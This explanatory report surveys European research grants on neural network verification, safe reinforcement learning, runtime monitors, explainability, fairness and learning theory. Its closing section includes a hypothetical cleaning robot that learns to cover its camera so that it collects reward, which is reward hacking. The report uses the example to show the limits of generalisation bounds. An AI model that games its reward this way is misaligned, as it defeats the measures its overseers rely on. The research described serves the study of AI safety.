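### FUN2MODEL: from yes-or-no answers to percentages

Kwiatkowska's second Advanced Grant was worth €2.4 million over five years, according to the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced Grant*. It started in October 2019, according to the university's *Projects* page. In the project's objective, on the CORDIS page *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, she argued that existing work on robustness covered only simple properties of networks that recognise things. She wanted guarantees for whole agents, which also must make decisions, deal with other agents and cope with uncertainty.

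One of the project's results helps when a proof fails. If the machine in the earlier example should brake only when the output is above 1.3, the interval [1.2, 1.8] proves nothing, because some inputs fall short. To find out how many, Kwiatkowska's team works backwards from the desired output to the set of inputs that produce it, called the preimage. Here the preimage is the set of inputs with 2*a* − *b* above 1.3, which fills 93.75% of the box.

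The exact preimage of a real network is infeasible to compute because the work grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. The team therefore finds a linear formula that never exceeds the network's output. Any input that puts the formula above the threshold also puts the network's output above it, so that input is certain to be safe. Splitting the box into pieces improves the estimate, and the user can stop at any point and keep the percentage proved so far. Kwiatkowska reported in 2025 that the team had tried the method on images of handwritten digits, with noise on every pixel and with patches that covered part of the image.

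The team also studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set and can therefore indicate when a prediction is uncertain. The guarantee for these networks is that the probability of an adversarial example in the region is below a small bound. The team could certify some decisions on low-resolution chest X-rays, but Kwiatkowska described the method's scalability as limited.

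To study agents, the team put neural networks inside games, as in the car park example. In another case study, a network predicts from video whether a pedestrian means to cross the road, and an algorithm looks for the driving strategy that makes a crash least likely. The pedestrian in the model knows everything and does whatever is worst for the car, which is a cautious assumption because real pedestrians are presumably easier to avoid.

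CORDIS's report for the period to March 2024, *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, also lists work on causal reasoning, trust between people and robots, and efficient robust learning. Proofs about networks were only one part of the programme the grant funded.

### SAFEAI and VeriDeL: making larger networks provable

Engineers can prove properties of larger networks either by training networks that are easier to verify or by building better verifiers.

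Vechev planned to do both in SAFEAI. The Recursive, a news site that covers technology in south-eastern Europe, reported that the award was €2 million and that 12% of the call's 2,651 applicants succeeded. SAFEAI passed the ERC's evaluation, but the EU probably didn't pay for it, because Switzerland was then outside Horizon Europe and the Swiss government funded ERC winners at Swiss universities.

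Training a network so that its robustness can be proved is called certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each example, while certified training reduces an upper limit, calculated from the verifier's bounds, on the error anywhere in the box around each example. Surprisingly, the crude interval bounds produce networks with more provable robustness than the tighter bounds. An earlier paper from Vechev's group traced this to the tighter bounds making the training problem too hard to solve. But networks trained with intervals lose a lot of ordinary accuracy, because the training penalises them for errors that the loose bounds allow but the network never makes.

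Müller and colleagues, including Vechev, developed a compromise that first runs an attack to find a bad point in the box. It then draws a much smaller box around that point and computes intervals only for the smaller box. The intervals start out much narrower, so they accumulate far less error on the way through the network. Because they no longer cover the whole original box, they can't be used to prove robustness, and a separate verifier has to check the trained network. On three standard image datasets, the resulting networks had higher ordinary accuracy and higher provable accuracy than those from earlier methods.

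Katz, the co-inventor of Reluplex, leads VeriDeL (CORDIS project 101112713). In his objective, in CORDIS's *Optimising the transparency and precision of deep neural networks' decision-making*, he writes that verification "only scales to medium-sized DNNs" (deep neural networks) and promises a framework for networks "orders of magnitude larger". He also cites networks that steer autonomous aircraft away from collisions, which researchers had shown could give wrong turning advice.

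One of Katz's methods is abstraction, which replaces a network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's. For example, if two neurons contribute 2*a* and 1.8*a* to the output, with *a* between 0 and 1.1, the verifier can merge them into one neuron that contributes 4*a*, which is never less than the true 3.8*a*. The merged neuron contributes at most 4.4, so if the safety limit is 5, the proof also holds for the original network. If the limit is 4.3, the merged version fails even though the true maximum is 4.18, and the verifier has to separate the neurons again. The method saves time if most merged neurons can stay merged.

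The publications in CORDIS's *Verifiably Safe and Correct Deep Neural Networks* include a new version of Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, and a method for certifying a classifier's outputs in aerospace. Others concern checking the verifiers themselves, which are large programs that can have bugs or make rounding errors. Katz and his colleagues want a verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separately verified program can check each step.

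### Are small pixel changes worth proving things about?

Real failures seldom look like the ones these proofs rule out. Tilting a camera by one degree, or photographing the same street in fog, changes thousands of pixels by a lot and puts the new image far outside the box. Nearly all the images inside the box contain a faint random speckle that an ordinary camera would be unlikely to produce. A car maker could therefore prove local robustness for a million photos and still know little about how the car will perform in snow.

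The grant holders concede much of this. In 2023, Kwiatkowska described the usual distance measures as a proxy for real similarity and called robustness to small perturbations too limiting. Her group has also computed safe radii for videos, perturbing the apparent motion between frames, and for news texts, replacing words with others such as synonyms. By 2025, she was asking for methods based on meaning instead of pixels.

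Katz is a co-investigator on Imperial College London's *Neural network verification in search of the missing spec*, a project led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University. The project starts from the premise that it is hard to guarantee a network has no bugs without a clear specification. VeriDeL's third aim is to find new kinds of specification.

An attacker who controls the file sent to a malware or content filter is not limited to images that cameras produce, which is an argument for pixel proofs. The argument is less convincing for a car, since someone who wants to cause a crash can put a sticker on a stop sign instead.

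A better reply is that the same verifiers also work on networks whose inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two planes. A range of values for each input defines a set of real situations, so it is useful to prove that the network gives safe advice in all of them. The objection is therefore strongest for vision networks and much weaker for small controllers.

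### RADDICS and DEUCE: learning without accidents

A robot that learns by trial and error can do damage while it is still learning. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a program known as the agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Its famous successes were in games such as Go, where an agent can lose a million times without doing any harm. RADDICS and DEUCE both define safety by what happens to the machine, so neither depends on an image's label staying the same when its pixels change.

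Krause's RADDICS built on his earlier method for safe optimisation, SafeOpt, which tests only settings that it can show to be safe and uses each result to widen the safe range. For example, suppose a machine's safety score must not fall below 0 and changes by at most 0.5 for each unit on a dial. At setting 0 the score is 1, so every setting up to 2 is safe. SafeOpt then tries setting 2 and measures 0.8, which shows that every setting up to 3.6 is safe.

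All of this depends on the figure of 0.5. If the score could fall by 1 per unit, it might have been −1 at setting 2. The actual method uses a statistical model that gives a likely range for every untested setting, so its guarantee holds with high probability, and only if the model's assumptions about smoothness are right. According to the objective in CORDIS's *Taking reinforcement learning to a whole new level*, SafeOpt still worked only for a few settings at a time and for tasks that start afresh after each attempt, and it needed a safe setting to begin with.

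The team made its most visible progress on the number of settings its method could tune. It used a new version of the method on SwissFEL, a large X-ray laser near Zurich, where it performed considerably better than earlier methods, according to CORDIS's *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The team also developed H-UCRL, an algorithm that lets agents with deep neural networks use confidence ranges when they plan. Besides robots and the laser, the project's objective had promised to tune solar power plants, but this report for the year to June 2024 does not mention that application.

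Jansen's DEUCE starts from formal verification instead of statistics. The grant is worth €1.5 million, according to VERSEN's *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022), and runs from January 2023 to December 2027. VERSEN is a Dutch association for software research, but CORDIS now lists the host as being in Bochum, Germany, so the grant seems to have moved with Jansen.

One of the project's main tools is the shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions while an agent learns. Before the agent acts, the shield uses probabilistic model checking to calculate the risk of each action and removes those whose risk is above a set limit. The agent can then experiment freely with the remaining actions.

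Shields are harder to build when the agent cannot see everything. A robot might estimate a 95% chance that it is in a corridor and a 5% chance that it is at the top of a staircase. If the risk limit is 1%, the shield has to stop it from moving forward. A reading from a better sensor might cut the chance of a staircase to 0.5% and allow the move, but it would take time or battery power. Jansen's team has worked on shields for agents with partial information and on agents that take a measurement only when they are too uncertain to act safely. According to CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, the team also produced one of the first systems for safe reinforcement learning directly from camera pixels.

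Jansen's models can also use ranges where VERIWARE needed exact probabilities. If each try of the radio alarm succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the probability of delivery within two tries is at least 0.9775. This is lower than 0.99, but it still holds if the radio is a bit worse than its designer hoped, although someone has to justify the range.

### VAMOS: watching instead of proving

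Henzinger proposes to monitor software that is hard to verify. The project's objective includes algorithms that rely on neural networks as an example. He would use part of a computer's capacity to run monitors, separate programs that observe the main software and warn or intervene when it misbehaves. His VAMOS grant provides €2,451,281 from January 2022 to December 2026, according to ISTA's *VAMOS*.

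A monitor can run on a network's inputs and outputs alone, without information about its internal workings. A network with a trillion parameters is therefore no harder to monitor than one with a thousand, provided that the monitor can recognise bad behaviour. However, monitoring does not prove anything about the network's future behaviour.

A monitor can catch a violation of a safety property, such as "the temperature never exceeds 100 degrees", the moment it happens. It can never catch a violation of a liveness property, such as "the system eventually answers every request", because an answer might still come. Henzinger's team extended this distinction from yes-or-no properties to quantities such as cost, and proved that every quantitative property combines a safety part and a liveness part.

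The team's fairness monitors apply this to a decision-making system. Suppose a bank's software has approved 62% of 1,000 applicants from one group and 55% of 1,000 from another. The observed gap is 7 percentage points, and by a standard approximation the true gap lies between about 3 and 11 points with 95% confidence. After only 100 applicants from each group, the same rates would have been consistent with no gap. The VAMOS monitors update such an estimate after every decision, with a proven error bound, according to CORDIS's *Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software*. They rely on the assumption that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. A bank that retrains its model every month might violate that assumption.

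The team has also built a prototype that can skip some events when the monitored program runs too fast. Skipping is sensible for statistics like the approval gap, but it could miss an important event. A monitor for a car also has to give its warning early enough for something else to take over, whereas a warning about biased loans is still useful a week late.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The best public measure of what verifiers can do is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. In 2025, 8 teams took part on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools, 30 sets and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition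 (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows some of the 2026 networks and the average time a tool had for each problem.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | Safe advice in a range of situations | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same class if each value changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds |
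| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same class after small pixel changes | 100 seconds |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Vehicle appears at about the requested distance | 17 minutes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class after changes to one pixel, several or all | 20 minutes |

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but they have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the box of inputs it must check into small pieces, which is infeasible with 3,072 inputs.

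α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. This would be alarming if the tool gave wrong answers, but the scoring punishes them heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150, so a single error cancels fifteen successes. The organisers can catch a false proof only if some other tool finds a counterexample, though, which is a good argument for the independent proof checkers that Katz's team is building.

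The transformers are of particular interest because language models are also transformers. The team that proposed these problems made its two networks shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to analyze them. The networks classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. For the images they misclassify, a proof of robustness would show only that they keep giving the same wrong answer, although the benchmark may include only images that they classify correctly.

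A language model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times larger than the bigger of these transformers and about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16. VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition and has been included since 2022. Verifiers have become faster and more versatile since then, but the competition provides little evidence that they can handle much larger networks.

Memory is one reason, because in the standard programs the weights and the bounds have to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single very wide layer can take 4 gigabytes before the verifier has computed anything. They split the work between two processors and cut the peak memory for one network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, but the bounds became much looser in deeper networks. Another version kept the bounds identical but cut peak memory by only 34 to 39%.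 Splitting memory among more machines will help, but the search will still be exponential.

Some researchers are working on transformers directly. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) aim for more precise proofs in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) names large language models as its eventual target. A weighted automaton is a machine with a list of states and a number on each move between them, which is much closer than a transformer to what model checkers such as PRISM were built for.

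In 2025, Kwiatkowska observed that models were growing more complex while the use of certification lagged behind, and argued that safety assurance needs more than verification. Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need an exact property to prove. An engineer can require a chatbot to give the same answer when a user replaces a word with a synonym, but nobody has an exact mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

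## 2017 to 2023: explanation, fairness and learning theory

Verification needs an exact property to prove, and fairness in something like a loan decision is hard to define exactly. Researchers who study such decisions have mostly tried to explain them individually or to compare how a model treats different groups. Others work on learning theory. The ERC has funded all three kinds of work. The table lists nine grants that began between 2017 and 2023.

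| Project | Principal Investigator | Grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Fosca Giannotti, Pisa | Advanced | Explaining one decision with simple rules |
| DEXIM | Zeynep Akata, Tübingen | Starting | Vision systems that justify their answers |
| ADIX | Francesca Toni, Imperial College London | Advanced | Explanations made of arguments for and against |
| FairSocialComputing | Krishna Gummadi, Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Advanced | Fairness in algorithms that affect people |
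| HumanML | Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Starting | Decisions that people and algorithms share |
| SAML | Isabel Valera, Saarland University | Starting | Algorithms that weigh the interests of everyone affected |
| SEQUOIA | Francis Bach, Inria | Consolidator | Training algorithms with guarantees |
| DYNASTY | Umut Şimşekli, Paris | Starting | How the path of training affects errors on new data |
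| GENERALIZATION | Shay Moran, Technion | Starting | How much data learning needs |

### Rules fitted around one decision

Giannotti's objective for XAI on CORDIS opens with the story of a wealthy friend whose bank offers a strangely small credit limit. A long investigation reveals that an algorithm lowered the friend's score because the former owner of the friend's house had bad credit. The grant was worth €2.5 million over five years, according to KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*.

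The project's core method is LORE, which Giannotti and five co-authors introduced just before the grant. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full. LORE explains a model after training (post hoc) and needs only the ability to run it on many inputs, not access to its internal workings. The hope is that even a very complicated model behaves simply near any one case.

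Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant. LORE then works as follows.

1. It makes about 1,000 variants of the application by mixing records and changing values at random, and over ten rounds it keeps the variants with the best scores. For half of them, the score of a variant *z* of application *x* is [same decision] + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − [*z* = *x*], where *d* is a distance between 0 and 1 and each square bracket is worth 1 if true and 0 if false. A variant at distance 0.1 with the same decision scores 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9, while an unchanged copy scores only 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the other half, LORE rewards a different decision.
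2. It runs the bank's model on the variants and records each decision.
3. It fits a decision tree, a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to those decisions.
4. It follows the applicant's path through the tree and reports the conditions along it as the rule behind the refusal.
5. It searches the tree for paths that end in approval and reports the ones that require the fewest changes. These are the counterfactuals.

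In one of the paper's examples, the applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Under the rule, the model refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. Four paths lead to approval. Two require the applicant to be over 25 and to change something else, so LORE drops them. The other two each need a single change, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job.

Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Another example uses data from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One condition of the rule that produces a "high risk" label is that the defendant is African-American, and in one counterfactual the label changes if the defendant is Native American instead. A defendant can't act on this information, but it would be useful to a lawyer or an auditor.

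On a set of German credit records, LORE's trees agreed with the model on 92.5% of the actual applicants. For the rest, about one in thirteen, the tree gave a different decision from the one it was supposed to explain. A single tree for all applicants agreed with the model 88% of the time. LORE's trees scored 0.988 out of 1 for agreement on the generated variants, but this is less impressive because LORE had built the trees from those variants.

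LORE predates the ERC grant, which mostly paid for later work. Giannotti's team adapted the method to images, time series and medical records, and found ways to merge many local rules into a description of the whole model. The project produced about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses, according to its final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, which also describes LORE as better than its competitors. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) presents a rival method that matched the model much more closely than LORE did in the paper's tests on real datasets. Each team ran its own tests, so neither result is strong evidence of which method is better.

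### Explanations in words and as arguments

Akata wanted a vision system to explain its decisions as people do, by giving reasons in plain language and pointing to the evidence in the picture. The University of Tübingen's *Two new ERC projects* (2019) announced the award. According to CORDIS's *Deeply Explainable Intelligent Machines*, the team improved methods for showing which parts of an image a network relies on. The team also built e-ViL, a benchmark for written explanations of answers about pictures. Much of the other work, such as identifying insect species absent from the training data, was only loosely related to explanation.

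A network's written explanation can describe an image correctly but misstate how the network classified it. For example, a network might recognise huskies by the snow behind them but write "because it has pointed ears", if the human explanations it learned from usually mention ears.

Toni considers most explanation methods shallow because they relate a model's outputs to its inputs and ignore everything in between. ADIX instead examines the inside of the network. It received €2.5 million, according to Brogan's *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible for health and law*. A method called SpArX groups neurons into clusters and treats each cluster as an argument that can support or attack others. In a hypothetical network for predicting heart disease, one cluster might respond to high blood pressure and support the conclusion "high risk", while another responds to regular exercise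 and attacks it. A doctor could then see that the exercise argument was outweighed, and by how much.

Guy Katz's project merges neurons to make proofs easier, whereas SpArX merges them to make the diagram small enough to read. Using fewer clusters makes the diagram easier to follow but loses more detail.

Toni also wants people to be able to challenge a model's outputs. The team planned a "wrapper" around the model that would change its outputs in response to objections, according to CORDIS's *Argumentation-based Deep Interactive EXplanations (ADIX)*. The model itself would not change, at least at first, because the person objecting might be the one who is biased or mistaken.

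### Whether the explanations are true

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on a given input. People can't judge this by how reasonable an explanation sounds, so researchers need to test for it.

A good way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose workings are already known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested two popular post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, on a model simple enough that the exact importance of every input was known. LIME resembles LORE but fits a weighted sum instead of a tree. SHAP averages the effect of each input over many combinations of the others. On a scale where 1 is the correct ranking of the inputs and 0 is no relation to it, SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of the number of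 samples, and only about six of the ten inputs it ranked as most important were in the true top ten.

Results also vary with the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME both failed a test of faithfulness 6% of the time on data about Californian house prices. On wine quality data, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%.

A further difficulty is that good tests can disagree. Two of them ask how the model's confidence changes when it loses some of its inputs:

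- *Sufficiency*: keep only the inputs that the explanation names. The less the confidence falls, the better the explanation.
- *Comprehensiveness*: remove the inputs that the explanation names. The more the confidence falls, the better.

In an invented example, a loan applicant has a low income and a new job, and asks for a large loan. The model is 90% confident that the bank should refuse. It would be 60% confident based on the low income alone, and adding the large loan would not change that. It would be only 30% confident based on the new job alone, but 80% confident based on the new job and the large loan together. An explanation could therefore attribute the refusal to the income or to the job, depending on whether it considers each factor alone or in combination with the loan.

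The income is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only the income lowers the confidence by 30 points, while keeping only the job lowers it by 60. The job is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the confidence by 30 points, while removing the income lowers it by 10.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that reversals like this can occur between any two of three common tests. They conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until the setting determines what kind of faithfulness matters, which seems right. An applicant who wants to know which single change would help most should care about comprehensiveness, while an auditor who wants to know whether the stated reason was enough for a refusal should care about sufficiency. But because the tests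 can disagree, a lender that is free to choose among them can influence the result.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, raise the more basic problem that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still give almost no information. They start with every function that the model could be, given its decision in one case, and discard those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex than the original set, measured by how well the functions in each set can fit random noise. They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

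Suppose the refused applicant learns that an income of 950 would have been enough. If the model can be any smooth function, it might approve 950 and refuse both 949 and 951. But suppose the lender guarantees that the model's score changes by at most 0.01 per euro, and an income of 950 scores 0.2 above the cut-off. Then the model must approve every income between 930 and 970, which makes the explanation useful to the applicant.

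That guarantee is a form of robustness, the property that Kwiatkowska, Vechev and Katz were trying to prove in the same years. Günther and colleagues also suggest explanations that hold throughout a region around the case. LORE's rules have roughly this form, since each covers a range of applicants, but LORE checks only a sample of that range.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or simply assumed it, and 44% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality. About three quarters still found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The survey was small and probably attracted enthusiasts. The team also used a language model to classify 617 papers on the subject from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified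 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and only 11% as including a user study.

Giannotti's project did better than most on the last point, testing trust among more than 200 health professionals. But greater trust is good only if the explanation is right. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges research in which explanations increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer too readily.

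### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Gummadi's FairSocialComputing received €2,487,500 in the 2017 Advanced Grant call. The proposal on CORDIS set out ten principles of fairness, and the group already had a technique for the first, non-discrimination. With "fairness constraints", an engineer trains a model for accuracy as usual but rules out any version that treats two groups too differently. The engineer still has to define "differently", and two reasonable definitions conflict.

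COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend, is the standard example, and CORDIS's *Foundations for Fair Social Computing* mentions the significant disparity in its accuracy across social groups. One definition of fairness is equal error rates, which means the program should flag the same share of future reoffenders in each group and wrongly flag the same share of people who will not reoffend. Another is equal precision, which means the same share of flagged people in each group should go on to reoffend.

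Two groups of 100 people might have reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, the program flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 10% of those who will not, so its error rates are equal across the groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Precision | 40 of 45, or 89% | 16 of 24, or 67% |

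A "high risk" label is wrong one time in nine in group A and one time in three in group B. People in group B can fairly object that the label is less reliable for them, although a judge will probably treat it the same way for both groups.

The engineer could fix this by being stricter about whom to flag in group B. If the program wrongly flagged only 2 of the 80 instead of 8, precision there would rise to 16 of 18, the same 89% as in group A. But people who will not reoffend would then be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A (10%) as in group B (2.5%).

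A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this. Let *p* be a group's reoffending rate, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and *f* the share of others whom it flags. The ratio of correct to incorrect flags is

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*t* / *f*).

This gives 1 × 8 = 8 for group A and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for group B. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the ratios can match only if *p* is also the same, or if the program never flags anyone wrongly. In practice, neither condition holds. Both definitions also rely on accurate reoffending records. These usually come from arrests and may be unfair, because if the police watch one group more closely, its reoffending rate will look higher than it is.

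Fairness constraints can therefore enforce whichever definition someone picks, but picking one is a decision about who should bear the cost of mistakes.

Gummadi's most tangible results came from auditing systems already in use. The team found that advertisers on social media could target job, housing and financial advertisements in discriminatory ways, and that the platforms' explanations of why users saw an advertisement were incomplete or inaccurate. Some widely used platforms changed how they operate as a direct result, according to the project's final report, and few of the nine grants had a comparable effect.

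### People in the loop, and effects over time

Judges and doctors usually see an algorithm's score and then make the decision themselves, but fairness research often treats the algorithm as if it decided alone. Gomez Rodriguez's HumanML project aimed to design algorithms for cases where a person makes the final decision. It received €1.49 million, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Starting Grant*, in a round with only 20 winners in computer science.

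An invented example shows why the combination matters. Of 100 scans, 80 are clear and 20 are blurred. A model reads 95% of the clear scans and 70% of the blurred ones correctly, while a doctor reads 90% and 85% correctly. The model alone gets 76 + 14 = 90 scans right, and the doctor alone gets 72 + 17 = 89. If the model reads the clear scans and the doctor reads the blurred ones, they get 76 + 17 = 93 right. An engineer who looked only at the model's average accuracy might work on improving it for blurred scans, which the doctor should be reading.

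The project's team tested its algorithms in several large studies with human subjects, according to CORDIS's *AI just needs a little of that human touch*. The team also designed models that predict how people will react to an algorithm's decisions. For instance, if a bank rewards applicants for having several accounts, people will open accounts they don't need.

Valera's SAML, which began in February 2023, concerns who gets a say in decisions and how those decisions affect people later. For example, a bank that lends to equal shares of two groups looks fair this year, but if more borrowers in one group default, their credit records get worse and fewer of them will qualify next year. Valera's team describes the population's circumstances as a state that changes with each round of lending. It then searches for the most profitable lending policy that is guaranteed to reach a fair state, which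 someone has to choose in advance.

According to CORDIS's *Society-Aware Machine Learning*, the team has also studied decisions that follow an approval. For example, a lender can approve two groups equally often but charge one much higher interest, which a check on approvals alone would miss.

### What a generalisation bound promises

Every method described so far assumes that a model will keep behaving roughly as it did when examined. Learning theory studies when that assumption is justified. Its main tool is the generalisation bound, a theorem that gives an upper limit on how many mistakes a model will make on new data, given how many it made in training.

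In the simplest version, a training algorithm uses *n* examples to choose one of *M* possible models. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as the new data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

The extra term covers the risk that the chosen model did well on the training examples by luck. This risk grows with the number of candidate models, because each is another chance for a lucky fit, and shrinks with the number of examples. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.022. A model that got 3% of its training examples wrong will therefore, with 95% confidence, get at most 5.2% of new ones wrong.

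A network with a million parameters is small by current standards. If each parameter is stored in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 32 million possible networks, so ln *M* is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the extra term is 14.9. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is below about 1,490%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take 4.4 billion images.

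Real networks do well on new images after far less training than that. The bound is correct, but it covers every network the algorithm might have chosen and every possible source of data, including ones nobody will ever encounter. Classical theory has subtler measures of complexity than the number of candidate networks, but Şimşekli complains in *Research Grants* that current theory still often becomes "vacuous" for large models.

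### What the theory projects proved

Bach's SEQUOIA mainly concerned the first part of the bound, the training error. It received €1,998,750 from the 2016 call, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Robust algorithms for learning from modern data*, a copy of the EU's project data. Training lowers a network's error in small steps, so it can get stuck where no small step helps but the error is still far above the minimum. Bach's team analysed how training can still reach the minimum. The team also gave what CORDIS's *Robust algorithms for learning from modern data* describes as the first mathematical proof that several passes over the same data can help. For training spread across many computers, it proved limits on how fast any algorithm can be. These theorems hold under stated conditions, and a network with a low training error can still have a high error after training.

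Moran's GENERALIZATION is about the second part. The grant is worth €1,433,750, according to Moran (2023), in *Shay Moran CV*, and its guiding question is how much data learning needs. Classical theory gives the answer for the worst case, which can be misleading. For example, suppose a spam filter memorises which senders are spammers and has to guess about everyone else. If there are 100 equally active senders, then after 500 messages only about 0.7% of new messages will come from someone the filter has never seen. But in a worst-case analysis, an opponent chooses the number of senders after learning how many messages the filter will get. The opponent picks 500 senders if there will be 500 messages, and a million senders if there will be a million. About 37% of new messages then always come from senders the filter has never seen, so it seems never to improve.

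Moran's team fixes the source of data and then studies the learning curve, which shows how the error falls as examples accumulate. This is closer to what engineers measure. According to CORDIS's *Modern Challenges in Learning Theory*, the team also showed that private learning is tightly linked to online learning. In private learning, the finished model must be almost the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time and an opponent may pick them. This surprising link lets mathematicians carry results from one problem to the other.

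Şimşekli's €1.5 million project, DYNASTY, tries to improve the bound by looking at how training moves through the possible networks. Training would never come near most of the 2 to the power of 32 million networks in the example. The team measures how complicated a shape the path of training traces, and has proved bounds on the error that depend on this shape. CORDIS's *Dynamics-Aware Theory of Deep Learning* reports that in experiments on transformers and other modern networks, the new measures correlated strongly with the gap the bound is meant to limit. That would help an engineer choose between two networks, but it is still some way from a guarantee such as "at most 5% of new cases".

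The team also studied heavy tails in training, where most random steps are small but a few are very large. Earlier work, some of it Şimşekli's, had suggested that heavy tails help networks do well on new data. DYNASTY's researchers proved that heavy tails can help or harm, depending on conditions the proof identifies.

### The dispute over foundations

By their stated aims, the three theory grants and HumanML are adjacent to safety research. The explanation and fairness grants are direct safety research if an unfair or unaccountable decision counts as a safety failure, and adjacent if "safety" covers only accidents and loss of control.

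The case for including them is that they supply foundations. Anyone who declares a system safe is predicting its future behaviour from limited evidence, and generalisation theory is the study of such predictions. Şimşekli writes in DYNASTY's report that it can be dangerous to rely on a technology whose behaviour nobody understands well, but a grant holder's account of a project's aims is weak evidence by itself. The proof by Günther and colleagues is better evidence. It uses Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory of how complex a set of functions is, to show that some popular explanations are uninformative. Regulators ought to know this, and they would not have learned it from another explanation method.

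Sceptics can argue that most of this work would have happened without the grants. LORE and fairness constraints both existed before the ERC paid for the projects built on them. Banks and hospitals want explanations, and the EU's AI Act gives people a right to one in some cases. Explanation was not a neglected subject either, with 617 papers at three conferences in two years. The objection is weaker for learning theory, since few companies have much reason to pay for a proof about private learning. The nine grants totalled at least €15 million. If safety was the goal, some of that money might have done more good in a less crowded field.

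The other objection is that the research doesn't address systems that pursue unintended goals. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. Its training error is zero because it gets the reward every time. A generalisation bound would correctly predict that the robot will also get the reward in new rooms, but it will do so by covering its camera there too. The bound applies to whatever quantity the engineers chose to measure, and here they chose the wrong one. It also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't apply if the robot moves from flats to hospitals.

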